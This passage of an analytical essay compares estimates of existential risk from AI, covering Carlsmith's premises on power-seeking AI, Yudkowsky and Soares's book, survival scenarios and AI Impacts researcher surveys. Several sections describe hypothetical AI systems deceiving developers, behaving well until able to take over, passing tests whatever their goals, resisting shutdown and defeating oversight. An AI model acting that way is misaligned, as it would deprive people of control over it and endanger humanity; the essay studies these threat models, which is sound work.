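The main reason to leave the response out is that people often want a risk estimate to help them decide what to do. A government considering a law needs to know how much danger the law would remove, and it can't learn this from an estimate that already assumes it will pass the law. A reader can see from the figures of 50% and 10% that a strong response lowers the risk by 40 percentage points, but can't work this out from the total of 14% alone.

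Shah's baseline suits the narrower decision of a longtermist choosing a career, who wants to know how much danger would remain if everyone else did what they were going to do anyway. An estimate that assumed nobody made any effort would exaggerate what her own work can achieve.

Publishing a forecast can also change how people respond. Maxwell reports that after Hubinger's and Coxon's posts, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the UK Treasury, called for a multinational treaty on the development of superintelligent AI. One politician's call is far from a treaty, but if a treaty were adopted and worked, the warnings would have helped to prevent the outcome they described.

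Suppose publishing a risk estimate of 46% would frighten governments into making a strong response 90% likely, while publishing 14% would reassure them and make it only 10% likely. The actual risk would then be 14% if the forecaster published 46%, and 46% if she published 14%. If the chance of a strong response rises linearly between those points, the only forecast that stays correct once published is 30%, because it makes a strong response 50% likely, which results in a risk of exactly 30%.

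Conditional estimates avoid the problem. If a forecaster puts the risk at 50% with a weak response and 10% with a strong one, a government can act on the forecast without making either number wrong. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about what happens if anyone builds superhuman AI would not be disproved if governments stopped everyone from building it. Forecasters can also give separate risks for different levels of political will.

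But nobody will ever be able to check an estimate that assumes no effort, because people are already working on the problem and so the world it describes won't occur. An all-things-considered estimate can count for or against a forecaster when its deadline passes, although a single warning that led people to prevent a catastrophe would look the same as a false alarm.

### Reasons to include it

Ord included society's response because he thought an estimate based on business as usual would overstate the chance of a catastrophe. People react to danger, and planners need to know what will probably happen. They also need to make the same assumption about the response for every risk they compare. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, roughly a third of his figure for AI. Comparing that with a figure for AI that assumed no further effort would exaggerate how much more dangerous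 AI is.

Shah cited work on fairness as evidence that AI researchers respond to problems once they see them. After someone noticed that AI systems could treat people unfairly, a large body of research on the problem followed. Developers kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his view, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophic failures, because developers can't repair a system after it has taken control.

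He also doubted that competition would make developers reckless, since extinction would harm the winner of a race as much as the loser. He was somewhat more worried about the United States and China both believing that whoever built AGI first would win everything. Coxon's account of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that this incentive to be careful is weaker than Shah hoped. According to Maxwell, Coxon thinks the company understands what superintelligence could do but keeps racing towards it for fear that others would be less responsible.

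In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, Shah, who now leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, said he knows of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment will happen by default. He still expects developers to see many of the problems in advance and deal with them. He does not base this on the good behaviour of present models, because his original worry was about systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and he thinks current AI is too weak to provide much evidence about those.

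He is also sceptical of promises, because he thinks an AI company can announce a commitment and later drop it. His example was the softer wording in later versions of Anthropic's safety policy, although he thought those changes were good. A forecaster who counts on companies to respond should therefore look at what they will have reason to do when the time comes, and give little weight to their pledges.

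Judging by his post as CBS News quoted it, Hubinger seems to have already factored the response he expects into his estimate of "more than 10%". If so, and if he expects the response to help, he thinks the risk would be higher if nobody acted.

### Why a low estimate is not a reason to do nothing

A forecaster's overall estimate may be low because she expects people to act. Suppose she thinks the risk is 20% with a weak response and 1% with a strong one, and is 95% sure that the response will be strong. Her total is about 2%. A minister who concludes from the 2% that no new law is needed has missed that the figure already counts on governments acting. If that government and others abandon the plans she was counting on, her estimate of the risk rises to 20%.

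The mistake is easy to make because another forecaster might say 2% and mean that the danger is small whatever anyone does, which would be a good argument against an expensive law. To tell the two estimates apart, the minister has to ask what the risk would be without the law.

Shah's 90% depends partly on people working on AI safety, so it is also not an expert's assurance that the problem will take care of itself. He told 80,000 Hours that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a significant amount of effort, and that this is why he works on it.

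Readers can make a similar error with high estimates. A forecaster may say 46% because she expects a weak response, in which case a stronger one could greatly reduce the risk. Or she may think the risk is 46% with a weak response and 45% with a strong one. Then the response she has in mind would hardly help, and the money would be better spent looking for something that works.

### How speed changes the response

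If AGI arrives early, there is no time for some responses, such as a treaty that takes years to negotiate. Suppose a strong response has a 10% chance of happening if AGI arrives in two years and a 60% chance if it arrives in fifteen. If the risk is again 10% with a strong response and 50% without one, the overall risk is 46% on the short timeline and 26% on the long one.

But fast progress might also alarm governments. If that raises the chance of a strong response on the short timeline from 10% to 40%, the risk on that timeline falls to 34%, and the gap between the two timelines shrinks from 20 points to 8. The 34% may be too low, because a hurried response would probably work less well, and the risk with a strong response might then be higher than 10%.

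In 2019 Shah cared less about when AI would pass human level than about how suddenly it would. If the strongest AI went from below human level to far smarter than any human within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more, though he trusted that number even less than his others. Nobody would then have time to notice a problem and fix it. He stressed that progress can be gradual without being slow. If AI reaches twice human ability, then three times, then four, developers can learn from each system before they build the next, even if the whole process is quick. Quick but gradual progress would leave time for technical fixes and very little for a treaty.

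Coxon made a similar distinction in September 2026. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he called events like the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, "warning shots" that make deals among American AI companies more realistic, and said they had made him more hopeful about coordination. But he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and he said that preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. If he is right, visible danger can lead a few companies to an agreement faster than it leads rival governments to one, though the agreement among governments may matter most.

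All of this assumes that people can see the danger coming. Progress inside a company may be just as fast without any public incident, which leaves little time to respond and gives nobody a reason to hurry. Deception would be harder still to respond to. In 2019 Shah said he would be very surprised if an AI deceived humanity into extinction and no earlier system had been caught trying something similar. His interviewer suggested that people might see the earlier failures but misunderstand them, then release a more capable system with the same fault. By 2026 Shah was stressing that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, so safety methods that developers test on weaker systems also have to work on the first system able to take over.

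## Arguments broken into steps

A forecaster can separate beliefs about timelines, alignment and society's response by splitting the path to catastrophe into steps. She estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of catastrophe. Readers who reject the result can then look for the step they disagree with.

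### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known argument of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which people build AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control to them.

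Carlsmith had in mind what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people. An APS system could be useless at many ordinary jobs, so it need not be superintelligent or even an AGI.

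He worries that power helps with almost any goal. A system that plans towards an objective will usually do better if it has more money and computing power and if nobody can switch it off. If its objective conflicts with what people want, it has a reason to work against them, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

The table gives Carlsmith's six premises and the probability he assigns to each if the earlier ones are true. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if the premise in that row were certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same.

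| Premise | Probability | Running product | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
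| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The third premise is about alignment, and Carlsmith found it hard to judge. A developer only needs a system that won't seek power in the situations it meets, some of which the developer can control, not a perfectly aligned one. He thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing would reveal many problems. But a system might pretend to be aligned, or a company might knowingly take the risk because its rivals were.

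### What moves the total

The timeline enters the estimate through the first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. A reader who is certain of that premise and agrees with Carlsmith about everything else would get a total of 5.1% divided by 0.65, or about 7.9%. Expecting APS systems even earlier would not raise the figure unless she also changed a later premise.

She probably should change one, because an earlier arrival leaves more time before 2070 for failures to happen and gives developers less time to prepare for them.

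Society's ability to correct failures mainly affects premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that the fourth premise is false, partly because he expected a good number of warning events before any failure did a trillion dollars of damage. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to avoid such a costly mistake. The fifth premise concerns what happens after that damage, which would be only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought the world might still respond effectively at that point. Someone with less faith in people's ability to contain a failure might double the probability of this premise to 80%, which would double the total to 10.3%. That change adds nearly twice as much to the estimate as becoming certain about the timeline.

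Carlsmith had in mind cases where people had limited their use of a risky technology. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have held back from cloning humans. But AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from its failures. Safe systems might also cost more or do less than risky ones, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage. And a misaligned system might behave well long after its release, until misbehaving has a good chance of success.

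In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises. A shorter timeline alone would have raised their product only to 7.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about something else too.

He cautioned readers against putting much weight on any of these numbers. With low and high guesses for each premise, his total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that the people he discussed the subject with most were heavily selected for being worried about it. Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. Their median total was about 9%, but the totals varied enormously, and a few were reluctant to accept the division into steps at all.

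Causing $1 trillion of damage isn't a natural intermediate step, because an AI that gained power by legal and profitable means might do no visible damage until people could no longer stop it. The third premise leaves open whether careful developers have built aligned systems despite the difficulty. If they have, the fifth premise depends partly on whether those systems can protect people from the misaligned ones.

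### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* examines the ways humanity could survive, rather than the steps to catastrophe that Carlsmith considered. It starts from an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two main ways each could be false. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that has such a reason.

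Their definition of destruction covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover AIs that take political control but leave people largely free in their private lives. They consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes each way of surviving harder than it would be over a few decades.

A technical barrier would have to hold for that whole time, despite the money and talent devoted to overcoming it. It would also have to stop AI at a fairly low level, because millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be dangerous even if none were superintelligent. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is further evidence against a barrier in the next few years, though not against one later.

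A ban faces different problems. Many people doubt the danger, ignoring it is profitable, and a country that stops alone leaves its rivals to create the risk anyway. Cappelen and colleagues consider AI accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban. But small accidents may change few minds, and accidents large enough to persuade everyone are much less likely. Developers will also be tempted to blame human error, or a fault they can fix in the next version.

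An AI's goals can be aligned without being benevolent. An AI interested only in obscure mathematics, for example, might leave people alone. But companies want AI workers that will help them beat other companies, so they will train systems to take sides in human conflicts. Even an indifferent AI may compete with people for resources or resist their attempts to control it. And if the first powerful AIs harmlessly left Earth, companies would build others that stayed.

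Detecting and disabling dangerous systems has to work nearly every time. Human overseers, shutdown switches and AI lie detectors can all fail, and small risks add up over a long period. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, people would have about a 97% chance of getting through thirty years but only a 5% chance of getting through three thousand. AI could help improve safety tools, but Cappelen and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to outpace them at times, and one such period could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

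To estimate the overall risk, they multiply the chances that each protection fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the risk is about 66%. The table shows the chance of success that five imaginary forecasters give each protection.

| Forecaster | Technical barrier | Ban | Aligned goals | Detection and disabling | Risk of destruction |
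|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Has most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Has most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is more than 6,500 times the strong optimist's, although their answers on each protection differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a forecaster who gives each protection between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. They put her estimate of the risk at 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, because four protections that each have a 75% chance of failing have a 32% chance of all failing (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

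They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a barrier or a ban will stop powerful AI must still allow a 20% chance that it arrives. To keep the total risk below 5%, she has to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then succeed.

That is a useful check on anyone who finds the danger too speculative to take seriously, because they need to be confident in at least one way of escaping it. But the five forecasters are hypothetical, and the difficulties don't establish whether a protection has a 10% or a 50% chance of working. The "at least 5%" figure also isn't an estimate for the coming decades, because a ban that lasted two hundred years and then collapsed would count as a failure here, even though it would have protected everyone alive today.

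### The argument that any superintelligence would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic, and they reach their conclusion without multiplying probabilities. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, and add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole" (quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*).

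Their argument begins with how companies make modern AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. They don't write the system's goals into it line by line, and nobody can read those goals off the numbers. Training on long and difficult tasks favours systems that keep working towards a result when something gets in the way, so capable AIs will act as if they want things.

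Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI's goals to be the ones its developers intended, because many different goals produce the same good behaviour in training. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy. Humans later invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI with options it didn't have in training might similarly satisfy its goals without doing what it was trained to do.

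A superintelligence with such goals would have its own uses for the energy and materials that people need to live. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win any resulting conflict. They also think people would get only one chance to prevent this, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure, as engineers usually do.

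The bluntness is deliberate. Many others who worry about AI prefer a moderate message that keeps academics, companies and governments listening. According to *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a clear one. Both groups also believe what they say. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, says that all that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct.

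Several critics think the book doesn't show this. *Reason* objected that it supports an extraordinary claim with thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of extraordinary evidence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and thought it didn't fully explain some premises. The *Lawfare* review lists three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

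The comparison with evolution gives some reason to think alignment is difficult, but doesn't make it certain. It shows that a selection process can produce goals nobody would have guessed from what it selected for. But developers, unlike evolution, have intentions and can test a system, look inside it and train it again. Carlsmith made a related point about chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer the process that produced humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers mostly train and test behaviour, and that a system clever enough to recognise a test can pass it whatever its goals are. Whether this makes alignment nearly impossible or just difficult depends on how well people learn to look inside the systems, and no argument from first principles can settle that.

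The critics have a harder time with the question of who would win. Carlsmith listed many obstacles to an AI takeover. The AI might need computing power, money, laboratories and human help, and might have to get them all without anyone noticing. A system that outperforms the best individual might still lose to a large organisation with aligned AIs of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that one can predict the result without predicting the method, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. Chess players start with equal forces, though, and an AI might start with far fewer resources than its opponents. But Carlsmith was writing about systems that needn't be superintelligent, and his obstacles matter less for a superintelligent one because it would be far better than people at getting around them.

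Lifland's 40% for success through hard technical work depends largely on using weaker AIs to help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods tested on weaker systems have to work at the first attempt on the first system able to take over, a difficulty Shah also stressed. They also doubt that AI can do the alignment research, arguing that a weak AI won't be able to solve the problem and that people would have to trust a strong one before they had solved it. The plan therefore needs systems that are skilled enough to help but too weak to take over. Nobody knows how wide that range of ability is or how long AI will spend in it, and this seems to be the two sides' most important disagreement.

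Critics of the company Mechanize accuse it of work that will destroy the world, and it has published a reply. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* describes the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and Mechanize uses the title to claim that such a case can't be proved wrong. That criticism is fair for the last step, which nobody can safely test. But researchers can test whether training produces unintended goals and whether AIs conceal them, and a long run of good results would weaken the argument even if it couldn't refute it.

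The book makes a good case that building superintelligence with present methods would be extremely dangerous, and a weaker case that everyone would certainly die. If the argument has six steps that must all hold, a person who is 95% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, she would have to be more than 99% sure of each step.

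### Whether multiplying steps gives the right answer

In reply to that calculation, Yudkowsky warns of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, hesitates to give any of them a very high probability, and so gets a small total for almost anything. Ten stages at 80% each give only 11%. Carlsmith took the problem seriously and tried a version with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. The similar result is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide steps that must hold.

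Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's total is a lower bound even for the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could still happen if one of his premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The gap is larger for AI catastrophe as a whole, which includes people using obedient AI to seize power or cause mass death. If three independent routes each carried a 5% risk, the total risk would be about 14%.

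For someone like Soares, who thinks disaster can come about in many ways, survival requires several things to go right. If it requires five, each with a 60% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is about 8%. Forecasters tend to get a low risk when they list the steps to disaster and a high risk when they list the steps to safety. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the forecasters disagree about whether one success is enough to save everyone or one failure is enough to kill everyone.

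The steps may also depend on each other. The method allows for this in principle, because each probability assumes the earlier steps, but people find it hard to account for everything they would learn if those steps happened. To estimate Carlsmith's fifth premise, a forecaster has to assume that companies have already deployed misaligned systems and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, probably after several warnings. That would be evidence that the world isn't good at handling AI, and a forecaster still picturing today's world will give too low a probability.

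Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. Each of three failures has a 20% chance of happening in the competent world and an 80% chance in the incompetent one, so each has a 50% chance overall. The chance of all three is 26%, rather than the 12.5% given by multiplying their overall chances, because the failures tend to happen together.

Success at one step can also make success at another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety tool that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Without a disaster to prompt a ban, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the tool and destroys humanity. If accidents make a ban more likely, then oversight reduces the chance of a ban by preventing them. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety advocates should put more effort into ensuring that accidents lead to bans, although they accept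 that preventing a particular accident may still be worthwhile.

### What an average hides

Combining several people's estimates raises a further problem, because the result depends on whether one averages their totals or their answers to each step. Suppose one researcher gives each of six steps a 20% chance and another gives each 95%. Their totals are about 0.006% and 74%, which average 37%. Averaging their answers to each step first and then multiplying gives 3.6%. Averaging the totals assumes that one of the two is right about every step, while averaging each step first assumes that either could be right about any step, regardless of who was right about the others.

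In a 2022 survey, 42 people from online forums that discuss AI risk gave probabilities for steps much like Carlsmith's, with no deadline. The survey's organiser ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplied the answers together. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. He argued that most analyses have overestimated the risk and that we probably live in a world where it is low, and he put the best overall estimate at 1.6%.

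The results are low because the estimates for each step are multiplied together. One very low estimate makes the whole product low, and high estimates for other steps can't make up for it, because even a probability of 1 only leaves the product unchanged. The wider the disagreement about each step, the more often a simulation includes a very low estimate.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, and it is much lower than the chance of catastrophe those simulations imply, which is their ordinary average of about 9.6%. To calculate a geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of estimates, and converts the result back to a probability. This can be a sensible way to combine forecasts of the same event, but it is the wrong way to average risk across the different worlds we might be in. If there is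 an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 10.8%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 2.5%.

A short formula shows why wider uncertainty alone doesn't lower the risk. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

average of xy = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much x and y tend to be high together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero, and spreading the guesses more widely around the same averages lowers the typical result but doesn't change the average risk. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, the covariance is positive and the average risk is higher. The simulations removed this pattern by mixing different people's answers. Keeping each person's answers together raises the ordinary average from 9.6% to about 17.3%.

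The organiser could still be right that a few possible worlds are very dangerous and many are fairly safe, which would make research into which kind we live in especially valuable. That research might start with whether people could contain an AI that had begun to seek power. The 14 of the 42 survey respondents who described themselves as at least partly expert differed from the rest mainly on this question. They thought there was about a three in four chance that people would fail, while the others gave roughly even odds. With Carlsmith's figures for the other five premises, the experts' estimate gives a total of 9.6% and the others' gives 6.4%.

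## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

Those 42 respondents came from forums where people discuss AI risk. AI Impacts has put similar questions to a much broader group, researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace has led four of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Her team kept most of the wording the same, so the answers give some idea of how researchers' opinions have changed.

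The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added four more venues and wrote to around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

### Four versions of the extinction question

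Most of the 2023 respondents answered two questions about extinction. In one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The table gives the median answer to each version, with the mean in brackets.

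| What respondents estimated | Deadline | Assumes HLMI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out extremely badly | None | Yes | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | No | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | None | No | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | No | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

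These answers don't fit together well. Losing control of AI is one of several ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the general question should get an answer at least as high as the question about control, but it got a lower one in both years. Each person saw only one of these versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap in 2023 is too large to attribute to chance. Mentioning a particular route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

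The answers about HLMI are also odd because, taken literally, they imply that AI is more dangerous if HLMI never exists. The mean was 9% among people who assumed HLMI would exist, but 16.2% on the general question, which leaves open whether it ever will. A more likely explanation for the gap is that people answer differently when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes, and that some may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad.

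The hundred-year deadline made little difference, probably because most of the danger respondents had in mind falls within a century. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047.

The choice between the median and the mean matters more than most of these differences in wording. On the general question in 2023, half the researchers answered 5% or less, but a minority gave very high figures that pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). A journalist could use the same data to report that "the average AI researcher" sees a 5% risk or a 16% risk.

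Kauk also put the general question to 241 AI language models in November 2026. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. He doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models have probably learned from published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Estimates from several chatbots may therefore just repeat the survey results.

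People may also struggle to express small risks as percentages. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People who had first seen the odds of other rare events gave much lower answers. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but some who wrote 5% may have meant that a catastrophe was unlikely but that they wouldn't rule it out.

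### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The two figures are comparable because the question, as Portfolio describes it, covers the same outcomes as before and again has no deadline.

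Researchers' opinions changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose only about two points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more of them choose 10%. Across all three direct versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% in 2024, compared with 41% to 51% in 2023, depending on the version.

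The commentator Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers in the new survey put the risk at 1% or below and another quarter put it at 25% or above, with a median of 10%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is roughly true of the size of the risk and of how fast AI should advance. On speed, 34% of respondents would be most optimistic about humanity's future if progress were faster, 34% if it were slower, and 29% if it kept its current speed. They agreed much more on safety research, which 72% thought society should prioritise more.

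These answers predate the AI hacking incidents of 2026 and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up. In a newer but small poll from October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AI that can improve itself might pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found this very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible. "Plausible" could mean a chance of 5% or 50%, and a major risk needn't be an existential one. More than a fifth also said that AGI already exists, so many may have had something fairly modest in mind.

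### Whether the risk answers followed the dates

The dates by which researchers expected AI to arrive changed a lot between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether researchers think AI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner.

| Survey | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | General extinction question, median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | No figure | No figure |
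| 2022 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

Researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, but their answers on extinction hardly changed. The mean probability rose by half a percentage point on the general question and fell by about one point on the question about control, while the mean for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell by five points. If researchers thought that losing 13 years of preparation made a catastrophe much more likely, these means should have risen.

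None of the questions asked in both years has a deadline, so shorter timelines wouldn't have raised the estimates just by moving more of the risk before one. The comparison can therefore only show whether researchers think having less time to prepare makes AI more dangerous, and it can't detect a modest effect. In Lifland's table, moving AGI from 2040–2060 to the 2030s raises the risk from 50% to 55%, an increase of a tenth. The same proportional increase in the 2022 mean would be about 1.6 points, but the margin of error on the change between the two surveys is nearly 4 points, because only 149 people answered the general question in 2022. The surveys could easily have missed the effect even if every researcher had agreed with Lifland about how the risk depends on the date.

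A much steeper relationship, in which the same move raises the risk by half, would have added almost 8 points. That increase should have been visible unless something else pushed the answers down at the same time. Public attention to AI risk grew sharply in 2023, with two widely signed open letters, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to discuss regulation, so researchers may have become more hopeful about the response even as they became more worried about the timeline. The 2023 survey also reached authors from more venues, although Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

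Between 2023 and 2024, the expected date moved another five years earlier, and this time the risk estimates also rose, by about two points. A single small rise is weak evidence, but it makes it harder to claim that researchers consider the date irrelevant to the risk.

The dates depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for the automation of all tasks but 2116 for the automation of all occupations. In the 2024 survey, the date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning each person's answers into a curve and then combining the curves requires further judgement calls. The forecasts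 for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than any particular year.

### Who answers and who doesn't

In 2023, 85% of the researchers did not reply, so the result could be badly wrong if those who did were unusual. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected they were, because researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else and made up 40% of the respondents, they would be only 25% of the field.

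AI Impacts has good evidence against a bias that large. Grace explains in its *FAQ* on methods that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, most of them probably before extinction came up on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The team also paid respondents, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

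Campaigners probably didn't produce Grace's 5% median. The best evidence for this comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are very unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI, and their median was also 5%. Respondents who had taken "a particular interest" in the topic made up only about a tenth of the sample. But the 5% is also less impressive as expert opinion, because people who had barely thought about the question gave the same median as everyone else.

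Other differences between those who reply and those who don't are probably small, or bias the results in the opposite direction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared 406 respondents to the first survey with 399 people who hadn't replied and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. In 2023, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did gave higher risk figures, so a balanced sample might have produced slightly higher figures overall.

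Researchers at companies are harder to reach than academics. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Staff at these companies see the most advanced systems first. In 2023 the median estimate was at least 5% in both industry and academia, but that doesn't show what staff at the leading companies think.

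Other critics object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised its framing and cited the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, in answer to an open question about what worried them most about AI, only 3% of researchers named a threat to human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can see a 5% or 10% chance of extinction in the distant future and still worry more about what AI is doing now.

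The open survey isn't clearly more representative either. Judging by its size, it appears to be the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that AI Impacts criticises for a response rate of only 4%.

### Specialists in existential risk

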